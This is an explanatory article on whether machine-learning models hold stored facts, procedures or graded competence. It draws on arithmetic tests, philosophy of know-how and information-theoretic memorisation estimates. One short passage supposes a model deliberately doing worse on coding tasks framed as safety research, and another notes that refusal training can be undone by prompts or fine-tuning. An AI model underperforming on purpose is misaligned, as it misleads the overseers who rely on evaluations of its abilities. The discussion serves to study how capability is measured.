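# Whether what machine-learning models learn is stored information or graded competence

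## The question and the terms it uses

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training rather than from instructions a person wrote. The best-known examples are large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT. After training, such a model can name the capital of France or add two numbers. Some people describe what it has gained as a store of facts. Others say it has learned procedures, meaning general methods for working out answers. People who quote a test score describe the model as more or less good at a task. Researchers disagree about how well each description fits, partly because the descriptions answer different questions. Two-digit addition is simple enough to illustrate this.

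The whole numbers from 10 to 99 give 90 × 90 = 8,100 sums of two numbers. Three hypothetical systems answer these sums. The first is a table with 8,100 rows, each giving a sum and its answer. For 47 + 85, it finds the matching row and returns 132 without doing any arithmetic. The second is a short program that adds column by column, as children learn to do at school. For the same sum, it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the 2, carries the 1, and goes on to 4 + 8 + 1. The third is a neural network that learned from examples. It gets 92% of the sums right, and nearly all of its 648 mistakes are on sums that need a carry.

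### What a test can and cannot tell apart

On a test of ten sums, the table and the column program both score ten out of ten. The network also does so about 43% of the time if the examiner picks the sums at random. If the examiner picks only from the 1,980 sums that need no carry, the network will look close to perfect however long the test is. Fifty random sums will reveal at least one of the network's errors in more than 98 tests out of 100. But no test on two-digit numbers can distinguish the table from the program, even one that uses all 8,100 sums, because both are always right.

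Random questions can also miss the hard cases. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) points out that the chance of a carry running through every column in a sum of two random numbers shrinks exponentially as the numbers get longer. The researchers therefore built a test by hand, with at least 500 sums for each length of carry chain. The accuracy of a small model that wrote its answers from left to right fell to 80% on sums where the carry ran through all 20 columns.

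Philosophers discussed the problem of the table long before language models existed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that uses a table to hold a conversation. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour. Suppose a very large team lists all those in which one party's remarks are sensible. The machine can then search the list for a string that begins with the conversation so far and type the next sentence. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Konigsberg (2026) applies the argument to AI evaluation in *Beyond Behavior*, arguing that no behavioural test can distinguish a system that reasons its way to an answer from one that looks it up, because the two can give identical outputs.

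That holds only while the questions stay inside the list. Block's machine needs a test of fixed length and a list far too big for anyone to write. An examiner of the addition systems can ask for 347 + 285, which is not in the table. The column program answers 632 if its author wrote it to repeat for every column. Nobody can work out from the network's 92% score what it would do.

The two systems also respond differently to damage. Deleting a row of the table loses one sum and leaves the other 8,099 intact, while deleting the carrying step from the program makes it fail on 6,120 sums. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes the same kind of test for neural networks, using a toy network that completes sentences about sights in Paris and Berlin. A network that has memorised each sentence separately might behave identically to one that passes everything about the Eiffel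 Tower through a shared internal factor, until somebody intervenes. Changing one of the internal links in the first network alters one answer, while changing the shared factor in the second alters all its answers about the Eiffel Tower.

An examiner can also change the rule, for example by keeping only the last two digits of each answer, as a counter does when it goes back to 00 after 99. This means rewriting 4,860 rows of the table but only one instruction in the program. The network needs further training, and the number of examples this takes is some evidence of what it had already learned.

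### Stored information, procedure and graded competence

Stored information is content fixed in a system that an investigator can count in bits or read out as particular answers. The addition table consists entirely of stored information, tens of thousands of bits of it. A procedure is a general sequence of operations that yields answers to cases that never came up in training, as the column program does with 347 + 285. (This contrast is similar to Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how.) Graded competence is an ability that a system has to some degree. An investigator measures it by how reliably the system succeeds, over how wide a range of cases, and how much time or computation it needs. For example, "right on 92% of two-digit sums, and worse where there are carries" describes graded competence.

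An ability can be both stored and graded, because the distinction between stored and procedural concerns what is inside the system, while the distinction between graded and all-or-nothing concerns how well the system works. If 648 rows of the table were misprinted, it would also score 92%, though it would still be only a table. The program would score 92% too if its carrying step failed at random about once in every thirteen carries. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the network is more like the misprinted table or the unreliable program. Its mistakes are better evidence, since random misprints would also affect sums without carries.

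A system can also use both stored information and procedures. A child who adds by columns still has to know by heart that 7 + 5 is 12, so the method relies on a small table of memorised sums. The network could likewise have memorised some sums and use a rough method for the rest.

A model's capabilities are what it can do reliably under suitable conditions, and its performance is what it does on a given occasion. A wrong answer to a badly worded question is poor performance, but the model may still have the capability.

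### The parts of a language model and how it gets them

A neural network passes data through layers of connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the weights as the strengths of these connections, which training adjusts when the network makes mistakes. The weights no longer change in ordinary use. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, and they differ from input to input. Anything a model keeps from its training is therefore in the weights, while its processing of a current input, such as 47 + 85, is in the activations.

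Language models handle text as tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) notes that in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token. The model therefore receives 47 as one token, with no separate 4 and 7 to line up in columns. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot's answer to a sum is the text this loop produces after the question.

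Most leading models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each contain two layers. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text, so that what the model has computed at 47 and at 85 can reach the equals sign. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the activations at each position separately. Each block adds its results to what is already there:

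new activations = old activations + attention output + MLP output

The attention output at a position depends on the old activations there and at every earlier position. The MLP output depends only on the old activations and the attention output at its own position. Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can remove or replace one of them and see how the answer changes. This is the closest equivalent in a transformer to deleting a row of the table or a step of the program.

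Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions, demonstrations or rewards. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data and the intermediate versions. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model then trains on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, which is rich in mathematics and code and already includes some instructions and worked reasoning, and after that on long documents. Post-training starts with example answers, moves on to pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, such as the correct solution to a mathematics problem.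 For the larger, 32-billion-weight model, everything before post-training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The difference in tokens is much greater. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion post-training tokens for the smaller, 7-billion-weight model, less than 1% of the pre-training figure. Most of the model's training text about the world comes before post-training, though token counts are a poor guide to how much each phase changes its behaviour.

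### Real models and the imagined systems

The network that scores 92% is quite ordinary. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

Carrying is also a weak point. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave leading models of 2025 random sums of numbers up to 100 digits long and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which still made some errors. In most errors, the model had either misaligned the numbers or mishandled a close carry, by carrying when a column came to 9 or failing to carry when it came to 10. These two kinds made up 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carry errors looked largely independent of one another.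 If each close carry goes wrong with probability *p*, a sum with *n* of them comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as it would in a column-addition program with an unreliable carrying step.

Other results fit that picture less well. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models tended to get the leading digit of a three-digit sum right when the next column settled the carry, but often failed when the carry depended on a column further right. This suggests that the models use a shortcut that works on most sums, somewhere between a list of answers and the full method.

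Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for evidence that a model had memorized a table of sums. At three successive stages of post-training, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct got 97.7% to 99.6% of two-digit sums right and 60.4% to 72.8% of six-digit ones, not counting unfinished answers. Dalton then searched about 2.6 million post-training records for the test sums. The records contained 76 of the 98 different two-digit sums word for word, only one of the 98 four-digit sums (9999 + 1), and none of the six-digit sums. Memory could therefore explain much of the two-digit scores, but the six-digit scores are much harder to explain that way. The search did not cover the pre-training text, but ordinary text can contain only a tiny fraction of the 810 billion sums of two six-digit numbers.

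Still, the model did not behave like a program that simply adds column by column. When Dalton asked for the answer digits from right to left, accuracy at the final stage of training was 56.9%, compared with 85.9% in the usual order. Column addition produces the units digit first, so the right-to-left order should suit such a program. The drop is only suggestive, because the two conditions used different sums and an unfamiliar way of writing numbers may itself be difficult. Dalton finds no consensus in the field on whether models reason abstractly or rely on memory and rules of thumb, and thinks they likely do both.

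The training data also provides evidence for a mix. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pre-training documents had influenced the answers of two models from Cohere. For factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared in the most influential documents. Those documents often showed a method, such as a formula or code for finding the slope of a line, and the same documents tended to be influential again when the numbers in the question changed. The estimates rest on several approximations and a sample of the training text, and the mathematics was simple, but they count against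 the view that a model must be entirely a store or entirely a set of procedures.

### Why the answer matters

The answer affects how to interpret a model's test scores. Ruis and colleagues note that benchmark questions often turn up in pre-training data. If a model has stored the answers, a high score on those questions is weak evidence that it can answer new ones, whereas a model with a general procedure should do about as well on both. The answer also affects how easily a model can be corrected by editing its weights. One edit to a shared factor could correct every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while separately memorised sentences would each need their own edit. Finally, it affects how far to trust a model outside the conditions of its tests. Budding describes an image classifier that scored well at recognising horses by responding to a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training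 set. The test scores did not reveal this because the test pictures came from the same collection.

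## What it means to say that a model can do something or knows something

People say that a model can add, or that it knows Paris is the capital of France, just as they would of a child. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how ability and factual knowledge are related in people. Some have recently adapted these arguments to machine learning, where the answer affects what tests of a model should measure.

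### Ryle on knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) argued against what he took to be the standard view of intelligent action, that people act intelligently by first considering a proposition about what to do and then acting on it. He called the view's defenders intellectualists, and his main argument was that the view leads to an infinite regress. Suppose a chess player's move is intelligent only because the player first considered a suitable maxim. Considering maxims can also be done well or badly, since a player may think of the wrong one or fail to see how the right one applies. The considering would therefore need an earlier act of considering to make it intelligent, and so on without end, so no intelligent act could ever begin.

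Ryle also gave examples of people who have the facts but lack the skill. A clever chess player could teach a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim, and the opponent could recite them all and still play stupidly. In an example Ryle took from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too and still cannot see that it follows. More statements of the same kind will not help, because the pupil lacks the ability to get from the premises to the conclusion. Similarly, a language model could describe column addition perfectly and still get 47 + 85 wrong.

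Ryle thought that knowing a fact also depends on knowing how to use it. Someone might have memorised the road distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a list. If they then learn how far Nettlebed is from Henley and still can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, Ryle would say that they no longer really know the distance from Oxford to Henley. He called merely having a fact "museum-possession" and being able to use it "workshop-possession". Finding a fact in a model's weights is evidence only of museum-possession.

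The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several intellectualist replies to the regress. The simplest is that people often use knowledge without considering it. Someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without thinking about that fact. If people can use knowledge automatically, the regress stops. Some of Ryle's defenders answer that even automatic uses of knowledge can be more or less intelligent, as when a driver remembers to check the blind spot. Intellectualists reply that an intelligent act can be evidence of know-how without being guided by further know-how. They add that if using a fact always took a separate skill, using a skill should take one too, and Ryle would face the same regress. The regress argument therefore works well against the idea that thinking must come before every intelligent act, but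 less well against the idea that a skill consists of knowledge.

### Stanley and Williamson's case for a single kind of knowledge

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue that knowing how to do something, like knowing that something is the case, is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. They oppose Ryle, who on their reading accepts this account only for knowing that and treats knowing how as an ability made up of dispositions to behave in certain ways. Their view is a form of intellectualism, but it does not require anyone to think before acting.

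Part of the argument that knowing how to do something is knowing a proposition comes from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a proposition that answers where she could find one. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form, so it should be true if there is some way of playing that she knows is a way she could play. One way is enough, just as one recipe is enough for knowing how to make pasta. The analysis also fits people who lose an ability but apparently keep the knowledge, such as a pianist who has lost both arms. Opponents reply that the pianist still has the general ability to play and lacks only the means to exercise it.

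The main difficulty is that knowing such a proposition doesn't seem to be enough for knowing how to do something. A swimming instructor could point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too". The beginner might believe this and still not know how to swim. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, gives the similar example of a person who knows that they should kick a ball in a certain way but does not know how to score.

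Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner does not know the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation", meaning that the beginner does not think of this way of swimming in the form that guides action. Critics have found the notion obscure or circular, and Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it does not solve the problem. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program, which represents a task practically by breaking it into operations the system can already carry out. The comparison makes the notion less mysterious, but it also brings ability back into the account, because nobody can represent swimming in this way without being able to carry out each step. A language model's knowledge of how to add would then have to include something very like a procedure, in a form the model can run.

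Other critics question the argument from grammar. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, says that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously, and several philosophers think that cognitive science should count for more than the form of English sentences. Russian also differs from English in having a separate verb for knowing how to do something, which never takes a question or a that-clause. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano but does not "know to play" it. Intellectualists suggest that the first half of this sentence means only that John knows how a person in general plays.

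A further objection is that a skilled person can cope with endlessly many new situations, and no finite list of propositions seems able to cover them all in advance. In *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*, Waights Hickman replies that the propositions can be general. A rule for carrying, for example, applies to sums that nobody has ever written down. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that all know-how is knowledge of propositions, a skilled system need not be a table of answers, because the rule for carrying can be stated as a proposition just as a row of the addition table can.

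### Whether knowing how comes in degrees

Ryle also argued that knowing how and knowing that must be different kinds of state, because only knowing how comes in degrees. In his example, a boy can know some of the counties of England and not others, but he cannot partly know that Sussex is an English county. People can, however, partly know how to do something, or know how to do it better than someone else.

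Pavese (2017), in *Know-How and Gradability*, tries to explain these degrees in terms of knowledge that is all or nothing. Suppose Gianni knows one recipe for tagliatelle al ragù and teaches John only how to knead the pasta. John then knows in part how to make the dish. Counting the recipes John knows cannot explain this, because he knows no complete recipe. Pavese proposes that the answer to a question such as "how does one make tagliatelle al ragù?" has parts, each of which is a proposition. John fully knows some parts and not others. On this account, someone who knows a better answer than another person knows better how to do the task. If every student in a class has found one way to solve a problem and Mary's is the most elegant, Mary knows best how to solve it.

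Zhang (2022), in *Gradable know-how*, argues that this leaves out reliability. Zhang imagines four species that know the same method of hitting a baseball but differ in their natural build. The first has no arms and never hits the ball. The best batters of the second hit it at most 12% of the time, those of the third, humans, about 40%, and those of the fourth more than 87%. Zhang holds that the stronger species know better how to hit a baseball, even though all four know the same method. An intellectualist could answer that they differ in strength rather than in knowledge. Zhang compares the best each species could do, rather than individuals' actual success rates, because using actual success rates would assume that know-how is an ability, which is the point in dispute.

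The dispute helps separate two ways an addition system could fall short. A network that adds each column correctly but never carries has part of the method, which fits Pavese's account. A program whose carrying step occasionally fails has the whole method but uses it unreliably. Pavese could say that this program knows how to add and sometimes fails to do so. Pavese's argument allows ability itself to come in degrees, so an investigator can measure graded competence without first settling what know-how is.

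### Harding and Sharadin's analysis of capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, ask what it takes for a model to be able to do something, leaving aside the question of knowledge. They treat the model as the mathematical function that its weights and architecture define. They count the wording of the prompt and the method of picking each token as background conditions. An examiner has to choose a set of queries, such as pairs of two-digit numbers, and decide what counts as success on each. The same query can be worded as many prompts, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

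They set three requirements for an account of capability and illustrate them with an imaginary man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

The first is reliability. If Kevin judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, so the examiner needs to show him a range of vases. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a program that picks every token at random, whatever the input. It could produce any answer a language model gives, but hardly anyone would say it could do the same things.

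An account of what a model can do must also separate competence from performance. A person may do badly at a task because they are distracted or the room is dark, without losing the ability to do it. Likewise, a language model's score can change with the prompt while its weights stay the same.

Finally, success must not be a coincidence. Kevin might have seen all the vases before and memorised their labels, or he might be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be battered. Either way, he would get a high score without being able to detect forgeries in general. Harding and Sharadin give a similar example for a language model. A user tells it to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but this is no evidence that it can add.

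Harding and Sharadin think that most machine-learning researchers work with a simpler definition, on which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. That allows for bad prompts, but it lets in coincidences. Their own definition adds a condition about trying, which they adapt from a long tradition in the philosophy of human ability:

A model can do a task if and only if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across queries when it tries.

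"Tries" does not imply that the model has intentions. It means that the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task. Section 4 of the paper offers a behavioural test for this, with two parts:

- The output changes when the examiner makes a change that matters to the task.
- The output stays the same when the examiner makes a change that does not matter to the task.

For addition, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The model told to output 57 fails the first part. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 would usually fail the second. A model can pass both parts and still add incorrectly. If it leaves out the carry and answers 122 to 47 + 85 and 123 to 48 + 85, both answers are wrong, but they still depend on the numbers in the right sort of way.

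To evaluate whether a model has a capability, an examiner runs many queries under several sets of background conditions and discards every output that fails a preselected test of whether the model was trying to do the task. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions. This procedure can overstate what a model can do. If a model answers 100 to every sum it cannot do, the examiner would discard those answers as non-attempts and count only the sums it can do. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any capability claim when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

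The result also depends on which changes the examiner considers. Harding and Sharadin allow only changes that the model could encounter where people will use it. They accept that if Kevin worked for an auctioneer who sold only vases he had already seen, he would have the ability in that job, though not in general. By the same reasoning, the image classifier that relied on a watermark could recognise horses as long as people used it only on pictures from its original collection.

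The condition about trying is useful for models that refuse requests. Post-training can make a model much less likely to produce hate speech, but suitable prompts or a little further training can still bring it out. Harding and Sharadin say that such post-training mostly changes how often the model tries, not whether it would succeed if it did. A model that would never try under any prompt is a harder case. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but people would probably say it had lost the ability. As a possible fix, Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model could succeed by trying something it has a real chance of doing.

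Poor work that looks like an honest attempt is harder to assess. Suppose a model did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed differently. Under the condition about trying, the lower score might not reflect a loss of capability, but an examiner could apply that condition only by recognising which answers were not real attempts.

Having a capability in this sense also requires less than knowing how to do something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. Joe does not mind the smoke, but he hates the way she taps on the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. Susie succeeds whenever she tries to annoy Joe, so she is able to annoy him. But philosophers on both sides of the dispute about know-how agree that she does not know how to annoy him, because she is wrong about what annoys him.

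### Tacit knowledge

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed an account of a network's knowledge that depends on what happens inside the network. Budding explains and adapts this account. Davies placed tacit knowledge between two other ways in which a system can relate to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it contains a statement of the rule and consults it, as a program does when it looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever happens inside it. This condition is so weak that a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to another about slit and round pupils. A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils could show which rule fits the network's behaviour better, but not what inside the network produces that behaviour.

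A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains no statement of the rule but has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and helps cause its behaviour. Davies set three constraints.

*Semantic description.* The system's inputs and outputs must represent something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the word "Paris" easily satisfy this.

*Causal systematicity* requires that when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism is responsible for all of them. Budding's toy network with a shared internal factor for the Eiffel Tower meets this constraint, but the network that memorised each sentence separately does not.

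*Syntactic structure* requires that inputs with the same meaning also share a physical property, which sends them all to the same mechanism. ("Syntactic" here does not refer to grammar.) For example, a network might have a unit that is active whenever the input is about the Eiffel Tower.

Davies thought neural networks failed the last constraint. They represent a word by a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern varies with context, so "coffee" has a different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". If nothing is common to all the inputs about coffee, they may not all engage the same mechanism.

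Budding replies that the inputs need not share an identical property. Language models turn words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same processing, which is all the constraint was meant to ensure. As evidence of a common mechanism, Budding cites experiments in which researchers edited a single fact in a model's weights and the change carried over to paraphrases.

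The argument has a gap because similar embeddings do not by themselves ensure similar processing. Budding's evidence that they lead to it comes from the same editing experiments that are meant to establish the common mechanism, so two of the three constraints depend on those experiments. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and notes that the edits sometimes missed paraphrases or changed unrelated answers, and that the model, GPT-J, was an early one. Davies's objection, however, may be weaker for language models than Budding allows. In many transformers, the token for "coffee" enters the first layer as the same list of numbers in both phrases, and the model mixes in the context only after that. Budding's looser constraint is still necessary for paraphrases that share no important words.

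Whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge is controversial, and Budding leaves the question open. People usually need the concepts of France and of a capital city to know that Paris is the capital of France, but Davies's constraints don't require a network to have concepts. Ryle had already rejected "implicit" knowledge as a way of saving intellectualism, because someone could have the supposed knowledge and still be a fool in practice. Davies's version is less vulnerable to this objection because a structure counts as tacit knowledge only if it helps to produce the behaviour, unlike the maxims that the stupid chess player recites but doesn't use.

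### What would count as evidence

These accounts differ on Block's machine, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a vast list. If knowing how is only a set of dispositions to behave, the machine knows how to hold an hour's conversation. It would probably also pass the behavioural test of trying, because it would give a different reply if the subject of a question changed and, if the list's writers had been careful, the same reply if the question were only reworded. Harding and Sharadin accept that their test cannot distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, and say that an examiner may then have to look inside the model. They also think it fair to say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase there is. On Davies's account, however, the machine has no tacit knowledge of the rules of conversation, because each reply depends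 on its own entry in the list and no common mechanism connects them.

An investigator of the addition network would also look for different evidence under each account. Ryle would want to see the network add unfamiliar numbers, find mistakes in other people's sums and use its answers to solve further problems. He would give little weight to a correct statement of the rule for carrying. An intellectualist who follows Stanley and Williamson could accept that a network knows how to add even when something prevents it from answering, but would need evidence that it represents a general way of adding in a form that can guide its output. On Pavese's version, the investigator could look for the separate steps and find some missing.

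On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, testing whether a model can add means measuring its success rate under the most favourable prompts, counting only real attempts, and altering the questions to rule out coincidence. A poor score under one prompt would prove little. The best evidence for tacit knowledge of the carrying rule would come from interfering with the network while it runs, to see whether a single change to its activations spoils all the sums that need a carry or only one. A network that had memorised all 8,100 two-digit sums would therefore be able to add, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, in a job that never involved larger numbers, but would have no tacit knowledge of the carrying rule.

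## How much information a trained model holds

A network that has memorised all 8,100 two-digit sums gives the same answers as a program that adds column by column, but it may need more than a hundred times as much storage. Information theory provides several ways to measure that difference. Researchers have used them to estimate how much a language model can store, and a 2026 proposal extends them to skills such as playing chess.

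### The addition table in bits

The two-digit sums have 179 possible answers, from 20 to 198. Suppose someone ignores arithmetic and fills each of the 8,100 entries with one of these numbers at random. In information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, less probable outcomes carry more information, and an outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. Each random entry has a probability of 1/179, so it carries about 7.48 bits. The whole table carries about 60,600 bits, or 7.6 kilobytes, and no method of storing such tables can use less than that on average.

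The amount of information depends on what the receiver already knows. Suppose someone hears only the answers to random sums of two two-digit numbers. They get about 13 bits from "20", because only 10 + 10 gives it, and 6.5 bits from "109", because 90 different sums give it. Someone who has also heard the questions gets no information from the answers, because each question determines its answer. Shannon's formula gives zero even if that person cannot add, because it does not measure the work of computing the answer.

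The Kolmogorov complexity of a particular table is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Nobody can compute this length in general, but any program that prints the table gives an upper limit. A Python program of 58 characters, or 464 bits, can print all 8,100 true sums in order. Fewer than one random table in a million can be printed by a program even 20 bits shorter than the table itself.

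A model that gets every answer in the random table right must therefore hold about 60,600 bits of information about the table. A model that gets every true sum right might hold fewer than 500 bits, or it might hold 60,600 because it has stored the sums one by one, and its score would be the same in both cases.

Description length extends the idea to rules that are only partly right. It adds the cost of stating a model to the cost of whatever the model fails to predict:

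description length = bits for the model + log₂(1 / probability the model gives to the data)

Take the table with 648 random misprints, which scores 92%. The cheapest description is the short program for addition plus a list of the misprints, about 8,600 bits in all. Now suppose that the 648 errors are exactly the sums whose units come to 11, and that each answer is 10 too low because of a missing carry. Another 19 characters of Python describe all of these errors, for a total of about 620 bits. Two systems with the same score can thus differ more than tenfold in description length. (Some researchers use the same kind of sum to judge probes, the small models that they train to predict a property from another model's activations.)

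### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Getting a language model to output a passage does not prove that it has memorised the passage. The prompt may have given the text away, or the model may have worked it out, as it could with the answer to a sum. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore measure how much shorter a description of the passage becomes when the model is available. They compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of that kind of text:

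memorisation of a text ≈ log₂(1/*r*) − log₂(1/*m*)

Here *r* is the probability that the reference model gives to the text, and *m* is the higher of the two models' probabilities. If the reference model can add, it gives 132 a probability close to 1 after "47 + 85 =", which leaves almost nothing to memorise. Suppose the training text had the misprint 131 instead. If the reference model gives that answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the trained model gives it 1 in 2, the trained model has memorised about 9 bits. Morris and colleagues call this unintended memorisation and count the rest of what the model has learned about the data as generalisation.

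This division differs from the one between facts and procedures. For ordinary text, the reference is a model trained on much more data, which has probably learned that Paris is the capital of France. That fact would count as generalisation, even though nobody could work it out from a rule.

To measure a model's total capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million weights and used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They memorised small sets of strings completely. On larger sets, the total information memorised levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of weights. For example, a model with 6.86 million weights reached 25.1 million bits, the information in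 about 36,000 strings.

The models' overall capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight (also called a parameter). It averaged 3.51 bits when each weight took up 16 bits of memory and 3.83 bits when each took up 32, so doubling the memory increased capacity by only 9%. These figures are lower limits, because training may not find the most efficient way to use the weights.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion weights could memorise 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the random-string experiments, where the largest model was 400 times smaller. But even a rough estimate is enough to show that such a model cannot contain all its training text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, about 520 tokens for each bit of capacity. However, models do not spread their capacity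 evenly across the training text. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, point out that commercial models can reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book.

### What happens when the data exceed capacity

Once a model is full, it can memorise only a smaller share of a larger set of random strings. Ordinary text also has patterns that a model can learn. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text with duplicates removed. As the training set approached the model's capacity, predictions of new text got worse. Once the set exceeded capacity, predictions improved quickly, and the model memorised less about individual passages. Researchers call this fall, rise and second fall in error "double descent". Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between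 passages, which leads it to learn general patterns. On the largest sets, the models completed passages from their training text hardly more often than passages they had never seen.

Models can sometimes generalise without a shortage of capacity, though a shortage may encourage it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers to divide in a number system that wraps round at a prime number, as a two-digit counter does at 100. They measured the task's size as if the answers were random, as in the 60,600-bit addition table. For the prime 113, half of the possible questions make 6,328 training examples, or about 43,300 bits. Some small models had more than enough capacity to memorise their examples, yet they got new questions right as soon as they got the training questions right.

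Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and learning to divide. They compared how long each model took to memorise the same number of random answers with how long it took to learn division. Small models learned to divide faster than they memorised. Larger models memorised so quickly that they usually learned the training answers first and divided correctly only later. For several primes, the smallest models to master the task had slightly fewer weights than memorising the examples would have needed, which is good evidence that they had learned something more compact than a table of answers.

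### Facts per parameter

Before the random-string experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated in *Physics of Language Models* that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They invented up to 20 million people and trained models on short biographies giving each person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and city of work. Excluding the name, the facts about each person contained 47.6 bits of information, of which the date of birth made up 16 and the employer about 8. The city of work added nothing, because each employer had only one city.

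How much a model stores depends on its training as well as its size. The models reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared about 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

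At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 2 gigabytes, compared with 3.6 gigabytes from the random strings. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit by which a model improves its prediction of an exact string. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, not the wording around them. A model could reproduce a biography word for word and still be unable to give its facts when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could give the facts after training on biographies that stated them in many different ways, and then on questions and answers.

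Later studies have found figures both close to 2 bits per parameter and well below it. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact in a set of up to 49,920 made-up facts. On the larger sets, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, with all weights counted.

Basareh and colleagues also found that the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They conclude that language models may store much more than earlier studies suggested. But each person or thing in their facts had its own token, so the table that turns tokens into numbers grew with the facts. On the largest set, this table made up about 99% of the model. The other 4,617 weights could not have stored the facts by themselves,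 because each would have had to hold about 150 bits. The result therefore doesn't show that a fixed number of weights can hold far more than 2 bits each.

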